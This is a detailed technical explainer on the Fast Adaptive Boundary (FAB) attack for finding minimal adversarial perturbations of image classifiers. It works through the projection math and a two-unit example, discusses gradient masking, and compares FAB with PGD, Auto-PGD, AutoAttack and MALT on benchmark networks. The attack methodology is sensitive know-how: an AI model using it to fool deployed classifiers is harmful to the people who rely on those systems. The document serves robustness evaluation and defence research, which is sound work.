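In a ReLU network, $w_l$ is $V_l - V_c$ from the program for the region that contains $x^{(i)}$. Within that region, the hyperplane is the exact boundary between the two classes.

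FAB first chooses the rival class $s$ whose hyperplane is nearest to the current point, using the same distance formula as DeepFool:

$$s = \arg\min_{l \neq c} \frac{|f_l(x^{(i)}) - f_c(x^{(i)})|}{\|w_l\|_q}.$$

This formula ignores the box, so the chosen class isn't always the one whose hyperplane is nearest among legal pictures.

The attack then projects two points onto the chosen hyperplane. Write $P(y)$ for the point nearest to $y$ that lies on the hyperplane and inside the box. The two projections give the steps

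$$\delta = P(x^{(i)}) - x^{(i)}, \qquad \delta_{\text{orig}} = P(x) - x.$$

If the linear approximation were exact everywhere, $P(x)$ would be the adversarial example for class $s$ closest to the original picture. But the approximation comes from $x^{(i)}$, and $x$ may be far away, so $P(x)$ is less trustworthy than $P(x^{(i)})$. FAB mixes the two, with a weight $\alpha$ on the projection of the original:

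$$\alpha = \min\left( \frac{\|\delta\|_p}{\|\delta\|_p + \|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|_p},\; \alpha_{\max} \right).$$

The weight is small when the current point is already close to the hyperplane, and it never exceeds $\alpha_{\max}$. The next point is

$$x^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{clip}\left( (1-\alpha)(x^{(i)} + \eta\,\delta) + \alpha\,(x + \eta\,\delta_{\text{orig}}) \right),$$

where clipping returns any pixel outside the box to the nearest limit. With $\eta = 1$, the new point would lie on the hyperplane, because both projections do. A slightly larger $\eta$ carries it past the hyperplane and makes it more likely that the decision changes. Croce and Hein used $\alpha_{\max} = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1.05$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.05 and 1.3 on Restricted ImageNet, with the same values for all three norms.

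If the network's decision has changed at the new point, FAB stores the perturbation if it is the shortest so far. It then moves the point back towards the original:

$$x^{(i+1)} \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\,x^{(i+1)}, \qquad \beta = 0.9.$$

This shortens the perturbation by 10% and usually puts the point back on the original side of the boundary, near it. DeepFool would have stopped at the first success, but FAB continues from the shorter perturbation. It crosses the boundary and moves back again, following the boundary towards points closer to $x$.

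### The final search

The best adversarial example, $x_{\text{out}}$, is usually a little beyond the boundary, partly because of the overshoot. After the last iteration, FAB searches the segment between it and $x$. Let $a > 0$ be the amount by which class $s$ outscores class $c$ at $x_{\text{out}}$, and let $b < 0$ be the same difference at $x$. If the scores were linear along the segment, they would tie at

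$$x_{\text{temp}} = x_{\text{out}} - \frac{a}{a-b}\,(x_{\text{out}} - x).$$

If class $s$ still outscores class $c$ at $x_{\text{temp}}$, that point replaces $x_{\text{out}}$. Otherwise, it replaces $x$ as the other end of the segment. FAB does this three times. This resembles a binary search, but it uses the scores to predict where the segment crosses the boundary instead of testing the midpoint.

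The formula printed in 2020 has a sign error in its denominator, $a + b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = -3$, the correct formula moves the point a quarter of the way back to the original, while the printed one moves it away from the original by half the length of the segment.

### Projecting onto the hyperplane within the box

DeepFool ignores the box when it projects and then clips the result, which can leave the point well short of the hyperplane. Suppose three pixels have the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the weights are $w = (4, 2, 1)$, and the hyperplane requires $\langle w, \delta \rangle = 1$. The shortest $l_2$ step without the box is $(0.190, 0.095, 0.048)$, which would raise the first pixel to 1.09. Clipping that pixel to 1 reduces $\langle w, \delta \rangle$ to 0.64.

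FAB instead finds the shortest step that reaches the hyperplane and respects the box. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, which contributes 0.4, so the other two have to contribute the remaining 0.6. How they share it depends on the norm:

| Norm | How the pixels move | Step |
|---|---|---|
| $l_2$ | In proportion to their weights, until they reach a limit | (0.1, 0.24, 0.12) |
| $l_\infty$ | By equal amounts, until they reach a limit | (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) |
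| $l_1$ | One at a time, largest weight first | (0.1, 0.3, 0) |

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) showed that this takes time proportional to $d \log d$, the time needed to sort $d$ numbers. For $l_2$, every pixel that hasn't reached a limit moves by $\lambda w_i$, with the same $\lambda$ for all of them. As $\lambda$ grows, $\langle w, \delta \rangle$ grows linearly, with a slope that changes whenever a pixel reaches a limit. We can sort the pixels by the value of $\lambda$ at which this happens, add up their contributions in that order, and find the linear piece that contains the required total. One linear equation then gives $\lambda$. The $l_\infty$ version works the same way with equal steps, and the $l_1$ version sorts the pixels by weight. Croce's (2019) PyTorch implementation for the Advertorch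 library, *fast_adaptive_boundary.py*, runs these steps on a whole batch of pictures at once.

Sometimes no legal picture lies on the hyperplane. In the example, the pixels can contribute at most $0.4 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.9$. If the hyperplane required more, FAB would move to the corner of the box nearest to the hyperplane, where all three pixels equal 1.

### The two-unit example

The two-unit network from earlier has the margin $4 - h_2 - 4h_1$, and its minimal $l_2$ perturbation from $x = (0,1)$ has length 1.698. FAB doesn't find this perturbation when it starts from $x$. Unit 1 is off at $x$, so $w = (0,1)$ and the hyperplane is the line $z_2 = 4$. Both projections give $(0,4)$, and the overshoot takes the first step to $(0, 4.15)$, where the decision changes. The backward step returns to $(0, 3.835)$. All later steps stay on the line $z_1 = 0$, because neither the gradient nor the pull towards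 the original changes $z_1$. The final search ends at $(0,4)$, at distance 3.

Restarts are meant to deal with this. Each run after the first begins at a random point on a sphere around $x$. The sphere's radius is half the length of the shortest perturbation found so far, or half a preset value $\epsilon$ if that is smaller. In the example the radius is about 1.5, provided $\epsilon$ is at least 3.

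One possible starting point is $(1.5, 1)$, where both units are on. The hyperplane there is $8 - 4z_1 - z_2 = 0$, and the current point is 0.243 away from it. The original is 1.698 away, so the ratio in the formula for $\alpha$ is 0.125 and the limit of 0.1 applies. The first steps are as follows:

| Iteration | Point reached | Distance from $x$ | Point after the backward step |
|---|---|---|---|
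| 1 | (1.745, 1.099) | 1.748 | (1.571, 1.089) |
| 2 | (1.726, 1.153) | 1.733 | (1.554, 1.138) |
| 3 | (1.715, 1.199) | 1.727 | (1.544, 1.179) |

The distance settles at 1.712 because the overshoot prevents it from falling further. The final search removes the excess. Its first prediction falls short of the boundary, since the margin isn't linear all the way back to $x$, but its second reaches the boundary at distance 1.698.

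In the trace, the point is at first displaced sideways from the shortest route between $x$ and the hyperplane. The backward step alone reduces this displacement by 10% in every iteration, and mixing with weight $\alpha$ increases the reduction to about 18%. In this example, the attack would reach the minimum without the mixing, but more slowly.

### When restarts help

About 27% of the points on the circle of radius 1.5 lie beyond $z_1 = 1$, and a run from any of them approaches the minimum. Another 48% lie in the home region, from which FAB returns to $(0,4)$. At the remaining 25%, both units are off and the gradient is zero. The formulas then divide by zero, but Croce's code replaces zero distances with a tiny positive number, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 0.1. The point drifts back towards the original until it enters the home region, and the run also ends at distance 3.

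One run from the input and nine restarts would therefore miss the minimum about 6% of the time. With 99 restarts, the risk is negligible. But these odds depend on the input having only two dimensions. If the network had 782 more inputs that didn't affect its scores, for a total of 784 as with an MNIST digit, a random direction would have almost no component along $z_1$. The chance that a restart lands beyond $z_1 = 1$ would then be below $10^{-100}$.

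For $l_2$ attacks on MNIST, Croce and Hein set $\epsilon$ to 2, which limits the radius to 1. With this setting, no restart in the example could get past $z_1 = 1$. They reported that the limit rarely applied in their experiments because the first run usually found a perturbation shorter than $\epsilon$.

Implementations treat restarts differently. In the Advertorch version, they work as described, and each run can shorten the best perturbation. The version Croce (2019) wrote for the AutoAttack collection always uses a radius of $\epsilon/2$. It discards any perturbation longer than $\epsilon$ and doesn't attack a picture again once it has found one within that limit. This suits a test at a single size limit, but an evaluator who wants minimal perturbations gains nothing from restarts after the first success.

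Neither PyTorch version includes the final search. In the example, they would return a perturbation of length 1.712 instead of 1.698, about 0.8% too long. The Advertorch version also computes $\alpha$ from the first picture in a batch and applies it to all the others, apparently because of a stray index. The limit of 0.1 on $\alpha$ keeps the effect small.

### From DeepFool to FAB on MNIST

Croce and Hein added FAB's components to DeepFool in stages to see how much each one contributed. They tested the variants with $l_\infty$ perturbations on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against perturbations of up to 0.3. Mixing in the projection of the original point improved on DeepFool even without a backward step. With the backward step, the variant with $\alpha_{\max} = 0.1$ beat the one with $\alpha_{\max} = 0$, both in a single run and with 100 restarts.

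They published the intermediate results only as curves, but they gave exact robust accuracies for DeepFool and the complete attack on 1,000 pictures:

| $l_\infty$ size | DeepFool | FAB, 1 run | FAB, 10 runs | FAB, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| 0.250 | 94.7% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| 0.300 | 93.9% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| 0.325 | 92.5% | 86.2% | 83.1% | 81.3% |
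| 0.350 | 89.8% | 48.7% | 32.0% | 23.8% |

The differences are small for perturbations up to the size used in training. At a perturbation size of 0.35, robust accuracy was 41 points lower with a single run of FAB than with DeepFool, and 99 more runs lowered it by another 25. The average size of a successful perturbation was 0.508 for DeepFool and 0.326 for FAB.

The experiment covers one network and one norm and doesn't isolate every component. All the FAB variants used the exact projection within the box, so the first improvement over DeepFool may come partly from the projection and partly from the mixing.

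Restarts helped much more on some networks than on others. On the same network, with $l_2$ perturbations of size 1.5, robust accuracy was 47.0% after one run of FAB and 12.2% after 100 runs. On the MNIST network with ordinary training, it fell only from 7.8% to 7.0%. Someone who tested FAB only on the second network could easily have concluded that one run was enough.

### The cost of a run

Croce and Hein count three queries per iteration: a forward and a backward pass for the scores and gradients, and another forward pass to check the decision. A run of 100 iterations plus the final search therefore takes 303 queries. LRA's solver could need up to 2.5 million for one MNIST picture if it ran 500 iterations in each of 2,500 regions, with one forward and one backward product per iteration. It abandons many regions early, so the actual number is lower. The projections add little to FAB's running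 time unless the network is very shallow.

The count of three is too low, because FAB needs a separate gradient for each class. Croce's Advertorch code computes them with one backward pass per class and runs an additional forward pass, making 13 passes per iteration with ten classes. The extra passes matter less if the software can compute all the gradients together, which Croce and Hein consider possible in principle.

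Fewer iterations often suffice. In the two-unit example, the run from $(1.5,1)$ is within 0.1% of its limit after ten iterations. Croce and Hein found that a few iterations usually gave good results, but on some networks more iterations lowered robust accuracy significantly. They used 100 iterations in most experiments and 300 for $l_1$ perturbations on Restricted ImageNet. The attack library torchattacks defaults to ten iterations and one run, so its default results may be considerably weaker than the published ones.

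### The targeted version for many classes

With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, computing every gradient becomes slow. For one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradients also take up about 600 megabytes of memory, since they consist of about 150 million numbers at 32-bit precision.

Croce and Hein therefore designed a targeted version, which fixes one rival class $t$ for the whole run instead of selecting the nearest class at each iteration. It needs only the gradient of $f_t - f_c$, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of classes. The first run targets the class with the second-highest score on the original picture, and further runs target the next classes in the ranking. The target only determines the direction of the search, so a picture classified as any other wrong class still counts as a success. The AutoAttack version targets nine classes by default.

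The targeted version can miss a close boundary with a class that the classifier ranks low for the original picture. Still, Croce and Hein found that it almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the standard version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while the standard version was almost always better on MNIST. Differences in computation alone can't explain the result on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. One possible explanation is that the standard version can head for the same nearby boundary in run after run, while the targeted version has to try others.

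### Why rescaling the scores changes nothing

Rescaling a network's scores can disable attacks on the cross-entropy loss, but Croce and Hein proved that it doesn't affect FAB.

Let $g = \kappa f$ with $\kappa > 0$, and suppose that the runs on $f$ and $g$ have reached the same point $x^{(i)}$. Every score difference and every $w_l$ for $g$ is $\kappa$ times the corresponding value for $f$. Multiplying a hyperplane's equation by $\kappa$ doesn't change its solutions, so the hyperplanes are the same. The factor $\kappa$ cancels in the formula for $s$, so both runs choose the same class. The projections, $\alpha$ and the next point depend only on the hyperplane for that class, the box, $x$ and $x^{(i)}$, so they are the same too. The highest-scoring class at the next point is also the same, so either both runs take the backward step or neither does.

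Both runs start at $x$, so by induction they agree at every iteration. In the final search, $\kappa$ cancels in $a/(a-b)$. If both runs use the same random numbers, their restarts also begin at the same points, because the best perturbation so far has the same length in both.

Now let $h = f + \gamma$, with the same constant $\gamma$ added to every score. The constant cancels in every score difference and has zero gradient, so FAB again returns the same output.

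The second argument works even if $\gamma$ depends on the input, as long as it is differentiable and the same for every class. For example, a network's log-probabilities are its scores minus a term that all classes share. FAB therefore gives the same result whether an evaluator supplies the raw scores or the log-probabilities. The proof doesn't cover the probabilities, because they aren't shifted or rescaled scores.

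Computer arithmetic limits the result. In the $l_1$ and $l_2$ projections, Croce's Advertorch code treats any weight smaller than $10^{-8}$ as zero. Dividing a network's scores by a million shrinks entries of the weights $w_l$ from about 0.001 to about $10^{-9}$. The projection then changes no pixels, so a run that starts at the original picture stays there.

### Networks without linear regions

Many current image classifiers aren't piecewise affine, so rLR-QP and LRA have no program to solve. Vision transformers, for example, contain attention layers and typically use GELU, a smooth activation that multiplies its input $t$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes another attack designed for ReLUs, which takes the logarithm of average activations and had to be modified for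 transformers because GELU outputs can be negative.

FAB needs only scores and gradients, so it runs on any differentiable classifier. Croce and Hein entered it in the public CIFAR-10 challenge, and it works on the challenge's networks without changes. Croce and colleagues had to modify those networks before they could use LRA.

On a smooth network, FAB's hyperplane is no longer exact. The linear approximation is a tangent that is correct at the current point, and its error grows roughly with the square of the distance from that point.

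We can see the effect by replacing the ReLUs in the two-unit example with softplus, $\log(1 + e^t)$, a version of the smooth approximation that Hein and Andriushchenko used in their experiments. The margin at $(0,1)$ is now 1.43, and the tangent hyperplane is 1.10 away. FAB's first step overshoots this hyperplane by 5%, so the linear approximation predicts a margin of $-0.07$ at the new point. The actual margin is $-0.51$, because the scores curve upwards along the step. An adversarial example exists at a distance of about 0.89, so the distance to the hyperplane isn't a lower bound on the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation.

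Hein and Andriushchenko showed how to obtain a lower bound for such networks. They divide the margin by the largest gradient norm within a radius $R$ of the input, instead of the norm at the input. The decision can't change within a distance of this quotient or $R$, whichever is smaller. With $R = 0.7$, the bound is 0.7 in the softplus example, so the true minimum lies between 0.7 and 0.89.

Smooth activations can also change the direction of the search. With softplus, unit 1 has a positive slope at $(0,1)$ even though its input is negative, so the first step increases $z_1$ and FAB finds the better side of the boundary without a restart. GELU dips below zero for negative inputs and has a slope of $-0.083$ at $-1$, so the gradient at $(0,1)$ instead directs FAB towards lower $z_1$, away from the nearest adversarial examples. A run from the input settles at a distance of about 3.34, although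 a perturbation of about 1.89 would be enough.

Restarts are therefore still necessary on smooth networks, and we can't infer from the two-unit calculations how many a large transformer would need. Croce and Hein's main experiments in 2020 don't show this either, because they used only convolutional networks.

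## Comparison with gradient-sign and projected-gradient attacks

PGD was the most popular white-box attack when Croce and Hein published FAB in 2020. Their comparison included PGD but not FGSM, its weaker single-step form. PGD usually increases the cross-entropy loss within a preset limit on perturbation size, whereas FAB estimates where the margin reaches zero. This difference matters most when the loss gradient provides little or no useful information.

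### Why PGD can miss nearby adversarial examples

PGD's result depends on its step size. In the $l_\infty$ norm, each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is very small, the attack runs out of iterations before exploring much of the permitted set. If $\alpha$ is $2\epsilon$, each step moves those pixels to one end of their allowed range, so the attack never tries the values in between. For their comparison, Croce and Hein tested six step sizes from $\epsilon/75$ to $\epsilon$ and kept the one that worked best on average: $\epsilon/10$ for $l_\infty$, $\epsilon/4$ for $l_2$ and $\epsilon/2$ for $l_1$. They point out that this search gave PGD an advantage.

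The loss can fail even with a good step size. For a network with two classes and a margin of $m$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla m.$$

With a margin of 5, the factor in front of $\nabla m$ is $1/149.4$, or about 0.0067. The gradient is short, but a sign step ignores its length, so the attack still moves in the right direction. With a margin of 500, the factor is about $7 \times 10^{-218}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the gradient as zero at every pixel. Its sign is then also zero, and the attack doesn't move.

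PGD's gradient starts to fail at margins well below 500. Above a margin of about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of the original class to exactly 1. The gradient then loses the part that would lower the original class's score and keeps only the part that raises the rival's, so many pixels may move the wrong way. Above a margin of about 100, the whole gradient rounds to zero. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect FAB, but dividing both by 100 would reduce a margin of 500 to 5, and PGD would work again.

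Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published defence. On a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the loss gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective unless the scores were divided by a constant. Without the division, even an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. A combination of four attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

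### Gradient masking

Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, in which loss gradients are too small or misleading to guide an attack even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. Rescaling the scores corrects vanishing gradients but not other forms of masking. For example, a ReLU network can be flat around an input because the relevant units are off, and some defences make the network's output discontinuous, so the gradient at a point is a poor guide to the scores a short distance away.

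Croce and Hein say that FAB resists gradient masking because its hyperplane depends only on the gradient's direction. This is true when the scores and gradients scale by the same factor. But FAB's distance to the hyperplane is the margin divided by the gradient's length, so FAB places the boundary too far away if the gradient is short compared with the margin. If the gradient is zero, there is no hyperplane.

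FAB is immune to rescaling but not to gradient masking in general, as a CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues shows. Instead of ReLUs, the network uses a discontinuous activation that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. It classified 79.28% of pictures correctly without an attack, and Croce and Hein found that FAB did not lower this percentage at all. An improved PGD lowered it to 32.34%, and a random search that uses no gradients lowered it to 20.44%.

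### The test on the Pang network

In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein tested PGD and FAB on a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss instead of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy against perturbations of $l_\infty$ size 8/255, using PGD on their own loss. They had found PGD on the cross-entropy loss much less effective. Croce and Hein ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with two step sizes, before and after dividing the network's scores by a million.

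| Attack | Robust accuracy, original scores | Robust accuracy, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step $\epsilon/10$ | 90.2% | 12.9% |
| PGD, step $\epsilon/2$ | 90.2% | 2.5% |
| FAB | 0.3% | not tested |

With the original scores, a larger step made no difference, as we would expect if the gradient gave PGD no direction. Rescaling the scores accounted for most of the improvement, and the larger step removed another 10.4 percentage points. An evaluator who knew about both problems could therefore have got close to FAB's result with ordinary PGD. FAB needed neither correction, which is an advantage for someone testing an unfamiliar network. But Croce and Hein chose this network to illustrate a failure of PGD, so it doesn't show how the attacks usually compare.

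### Results by norm

For a broader comparison, Croce and Hein attacked three networks each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. For each dataset, one network had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training against $l_\infty$ or $l_2$ perturbations. They measured robust accuracy at five perturbation sizes per network and norm, which gives 30 settings per norm for MNIST and CIFAR-10 together and 15 for Restricted ImageNet. PGD and FAB each used 100 starts on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 10 on Restricted ImageNet, or 5 for $l_1$.

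The table gives the average robust accuracy under PGD, FAB and the best of the other attacks in each comparison. EAD, the Elastic-net Attack, is a penalty method for $l_1$. SparseFool is a variant of DeepFool that changes few pixels. The $l_\infty$ averages that exclude the $l_\infty$-trained MNIST network were calculated from Croce and Hein's results for the individual networks. Croce and Hein calculated the other averages.

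| Networks | Norm | PGD | FAB | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | $l_\infty$ | 46.07% | 45.47% | DeepFool, 58.81% |
| | $l_2$ | 44.94% | 35.57% | LRA, 36.97% |
| | $l_1$ | 49.51% | 29.46% | EAD, 35.79% |
| The same without the $l_\infty$-trained MNIST network | $l_\infty$ | 41.2% | 39.4% | DeepFool, 51.9% |
| | $l_2$ | 42.95% | 39.57% | LRA, 40.25% |
| | $l_1$ | 43.82% | 32.06% | EAD, 32.56% |
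| Restricted ImageNet | $l_\infty$ | 26.91% | 27.83% | DeepFool, 35.61% |
| | $l_2$ | 31.75% | 33.24% | DeepFool, 45.69% |
| | $l_1$ | 40.64% | 38.12% | SparseFool, 71.31% |

In the $l_\infty$ norm, where PGD uses gradient signs, the two attacks were nearly equal on MNIST and CIFAR-10. FAB had the lower average, but in its worst setting it was 17.1 points above the best attack, compared with 10.7 for PGD. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly better in $l_\infty$ and $l_2$, and FAB in $l_1$. FAB was never more than 3.4 points above the best attack on this dataset.

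### How much depends on one MNIST network

About 70% of FAB's lead over PGD in $l_2$, and about half of it in $l_1$, comes from the $l_\infty$-trained MNIST network, on which older attacks had already shown large errors in the 2019 experiments. At an $l_1$ perturbation size of 7.5, for example, PGD left 79.0% robust accuracy on this network and FAB left 5.0%. Without this network, FAB's lead over PGD shrinks from 9.4 to 3.4 points in $l_2$ and from 20.1 to 11.8 points in $l_1$, and its lead over EAD shrinks from 6.3 points to 0.5.

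The same network also produced FAB's worst result. At an $l_\infty$ size of 0.325, just above the size used in training, robust accuracy was 81.3% under FAB and 64.7% under PGD. Without this network, FAB's lead in $l_\infty$ grows from 0.6 to 1.8 points. PGD can evidently work well against a network in one norm and fail against it in another, so good $l_\infty$ results don't show that PGD will be reliable in $l_2$.

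Most of the remaining lead in $l_2$ comes from the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On the $l_\infty$-trained one, PGD almost stopped improving as the limit grew:

| $l_2$ size | DeepFool | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 1 start | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 53.0% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| 0.75 | 41.4% | 37.4% | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| 1.00 | 32.6% | 33.8% | 22.2% | 21.4% |
| 1.25 | 24.2% | 33.2% | 12.2% | 11.2% |

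At a perturbation size of 1.25, DeepFool left fewer pictures correctly classified than PGD did with 100 starts. DeepFool is a weak attack, but it uses the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss, so PGD probably failed because of its loss rather than a lack of computing time. Vanishing gradients on pictures that the network classifies with high confidence would produce this pattern, but Croce and Hein didn't test this.

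### Computing time

Croce and Hein gave PGD 150 iterations and FAB 100 to equalise their computation, but FAB was slower for a single size limit because it needed extra gradients that they didn't count. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD with 100 starts took 31,900 seconds to cover five $l_\infty$ or $l_2$ sizes, while FAB took 12,093 seconds to cover every size at once. PGD would have needed about 6,400 seconds for one size, roughly half of FAB's time.

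FAB with 10 starts took only 1,209 seconds. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10, it reduced the models' average robust accuracy to 46.18% in $l_\infty$, 36.41% in $l_2$ and 33.26% in $l_1$. It was about as strong as PGD with 100 starts in $l_\infty$ and clearly stronger in $l_2$ and $l_1$. Except on Restricted ImageNet, an evaluator with little time would have learned more from a short run of FAB than from a long run of PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

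### Auto-PGD: an adaptive step and a different loss

PGD's step size and loss aren't essential to the method, and in the same year Croce and Hein replaced both. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of $2\epsilon$ and halves it when progress slows. With a budget of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step in either of two cases:

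- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check have raised the loss.
- The best loss hasn't improved since the last check, and the step size didn't change at that check.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Large early steps explore the permitted set, and smaller later steps refine the best point. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the search stable while the steps are large. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations.

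The new loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another name for the class scores. Let $y$ be the correct class and let $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ be the three highest scores. The loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The DLR loss is positive only when the classifier makes a mistake. For scores of 5, 0 and $-5$, with the first class correct, the loss is $-5/10 = -0.5$. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives $-500/1000$, the same value, so the loss and its gradient don't depend on the scale. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change them either. DLR therefore has the same two invariances as FAB, although it needs at least three classes.

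An attack that targets a particular class $t$ replaces the numerator with $z_y - z_t$. If the target had the third-highest score, the original denominator would make the loss constant at $-1$. The targeted version therefore uses the denominator $z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})/2$.

Croce and Hein tested both changes on 43 networks designed for $l_\infty$ robustness. They compared APGD with the fixed-step version of PGD that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. That version used momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$. They also included the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, which is the highest score of any incorrect class minus the correct class's score.

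| Loss | Fixed step: average robust accuracy | APGD: average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while adapting the step lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. The older margin loss could thus provide much of the improvement, but DLR was safer. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

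### FAB against Auto-PGD

FAB initially outperformed APGD, the improved version of PGD. Croce and Hein ran FAB and APGD with the DLR loss on 24 CIFAR-10 networks at an $l_\infty$ perturbation size of 8/255, using five random restarts and no fixed target class. FAB gave lower robust accuracy on all 24.

APGD moved ahead of FAB when each attack targeted the nine highest-scoring rival classes in turn, doing better on 19 of the 24 networks, with FAB better on four and one tie. On a network by Zhang and Xu, targeting lowered APGD's result from 49.40% to 37.54%, but FAB's only from 40.36% to 38.99%. Standard FAB already selects the nearest linearised boundary at each step, which may be why targeting helped it less. The targeted attacks also used nine runs instead of five restarts, so part of the improvement may come from extra computation.

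### FAB's role in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. They fixed all the settings in advance so that evaluators have nothing to tune. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) gives the maximum number of forward and backward passes each attack needs per picture. The last column of the table shows how often each attack gave the lowest robust accuracy by itself on the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested.

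| Member | Runs per picture | Passes | Lowest result alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 | 0 networks |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 | 33 networks |
| Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 2,727 | 5 networks |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 9 networks |

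On the other two networks, targeted APGD tied with FAB or with Square Attack. On 48 of the 49 networks, the ensemble found lower robust accuracy than the defences' designers had reported, and on 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points. FAB alone found lower accuracy than 39 of the published results, and targeted APGD alone found lower accuracy than 45.

Croce and Hein report in the FAB paper that FAB gave the best results in most of these tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This claim fits the comparison of untargeted attacks, but not the results for the four attacks in AutoAttack.

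An attack in an ensemble that comes second on a network can still fool it on images that the other attacks miss. Croce and Hein don't report AutoAttack's results without FAB, but FAB can't have lowered the ensemble's robust accuracy by more than the difference between targeted APGD alone and the full ensemble. This difference was zero on 11 of the 49 networks. It was at most 0.07 points on 14 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that they attacked at 8/255.

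The largest difference between targeted APGD alone and all four attacks together was 4.26 points, on a network by Wang and Zhang. Targeted APGD left 33.61% of the test pictures correctly classified, targeted FAB left 31.19%, and the four attacks together left 29.35%. FAB must therefore have broken at least 2.42% of the test pictures that targeted APGD had missed. It probably added little on most of the networks and a useful amount on a few.

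FAB is a poor choice for defences that add randomness to the classifier. Its adversarial examples lie on or very near the decision boundary, so a small random change in the scores can undo them. Croce and Hein generated adversarial examples for one such network while ignoring the randomness of its scores. FAB left 63.07% robust accuracy, compared with 11.69% for APGD on the cross-entropy loss. They didn't run FAB on most randomised defences.

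### Use in RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as the standard test for its public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. FAB runs third, after both versions of APGD, so a low number of additional successes doesn't measure how strong it is on its own.

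The leaderboard fixes one size limit for each dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for $l_\infty$ perturbations on CIFAR-10, so it does not use FAB's ability to cover every size in one run. It also excludes networks that have mostly zero gradients, contain random components or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness. AutoAttack can still flag an eligible network's result as potentially unreliable, and a separate column records any lower robust accuracy from another attack.

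AutoAttack was still widely used in 2026. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) calls it the de facto gold standard, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures vulnerability by the leaderboard's robust accuracies. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still lists FAB as one of AutoAttack's four attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) say RobustBench's ranking depends on AutoAttack, but they criticise its reliance on a single size limit.

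### MALT: choosing targets by estimated distance

ImageNet has 999 rival classes, and the one with the nearest boundary may not be among the nine that AutoAttack targets. Melamed and colleagues proposed a different ranking, called mesoscopic almost linearity targeting (MALT). For each of the 100 highest-scoring rivals, it divides the margin by the length of the margin's gradient:

$$\frac{f_c(x)-f_l(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_l(x)\|}.$$

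This is the distance estimate that DeepFool and FAB compute at every step, but MALT computes it only once, at the original picture. APGD then attacks the nine classes with the smallest values. Suppose one class has a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 1, and another has a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 6. AutoAttack would rank the first class higher because it has the higher score, while MALT would rank the second higher because its estimated distance is 0.5 instead of 2. On two ImageNet pictures that AutoAttack failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

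The printed lemma behind this ranking has a sign error. It takes the minimum of a ratio that is negative for every rival class, which would give the farthest class instead of the nearest. The lemma also concerns $l_2$ perturbations, but the tests used $l_\infty$, for which the distance formula divides by the $l_1$ norm of the gradient. The ranking is therefore a heuristic even for a linear network.

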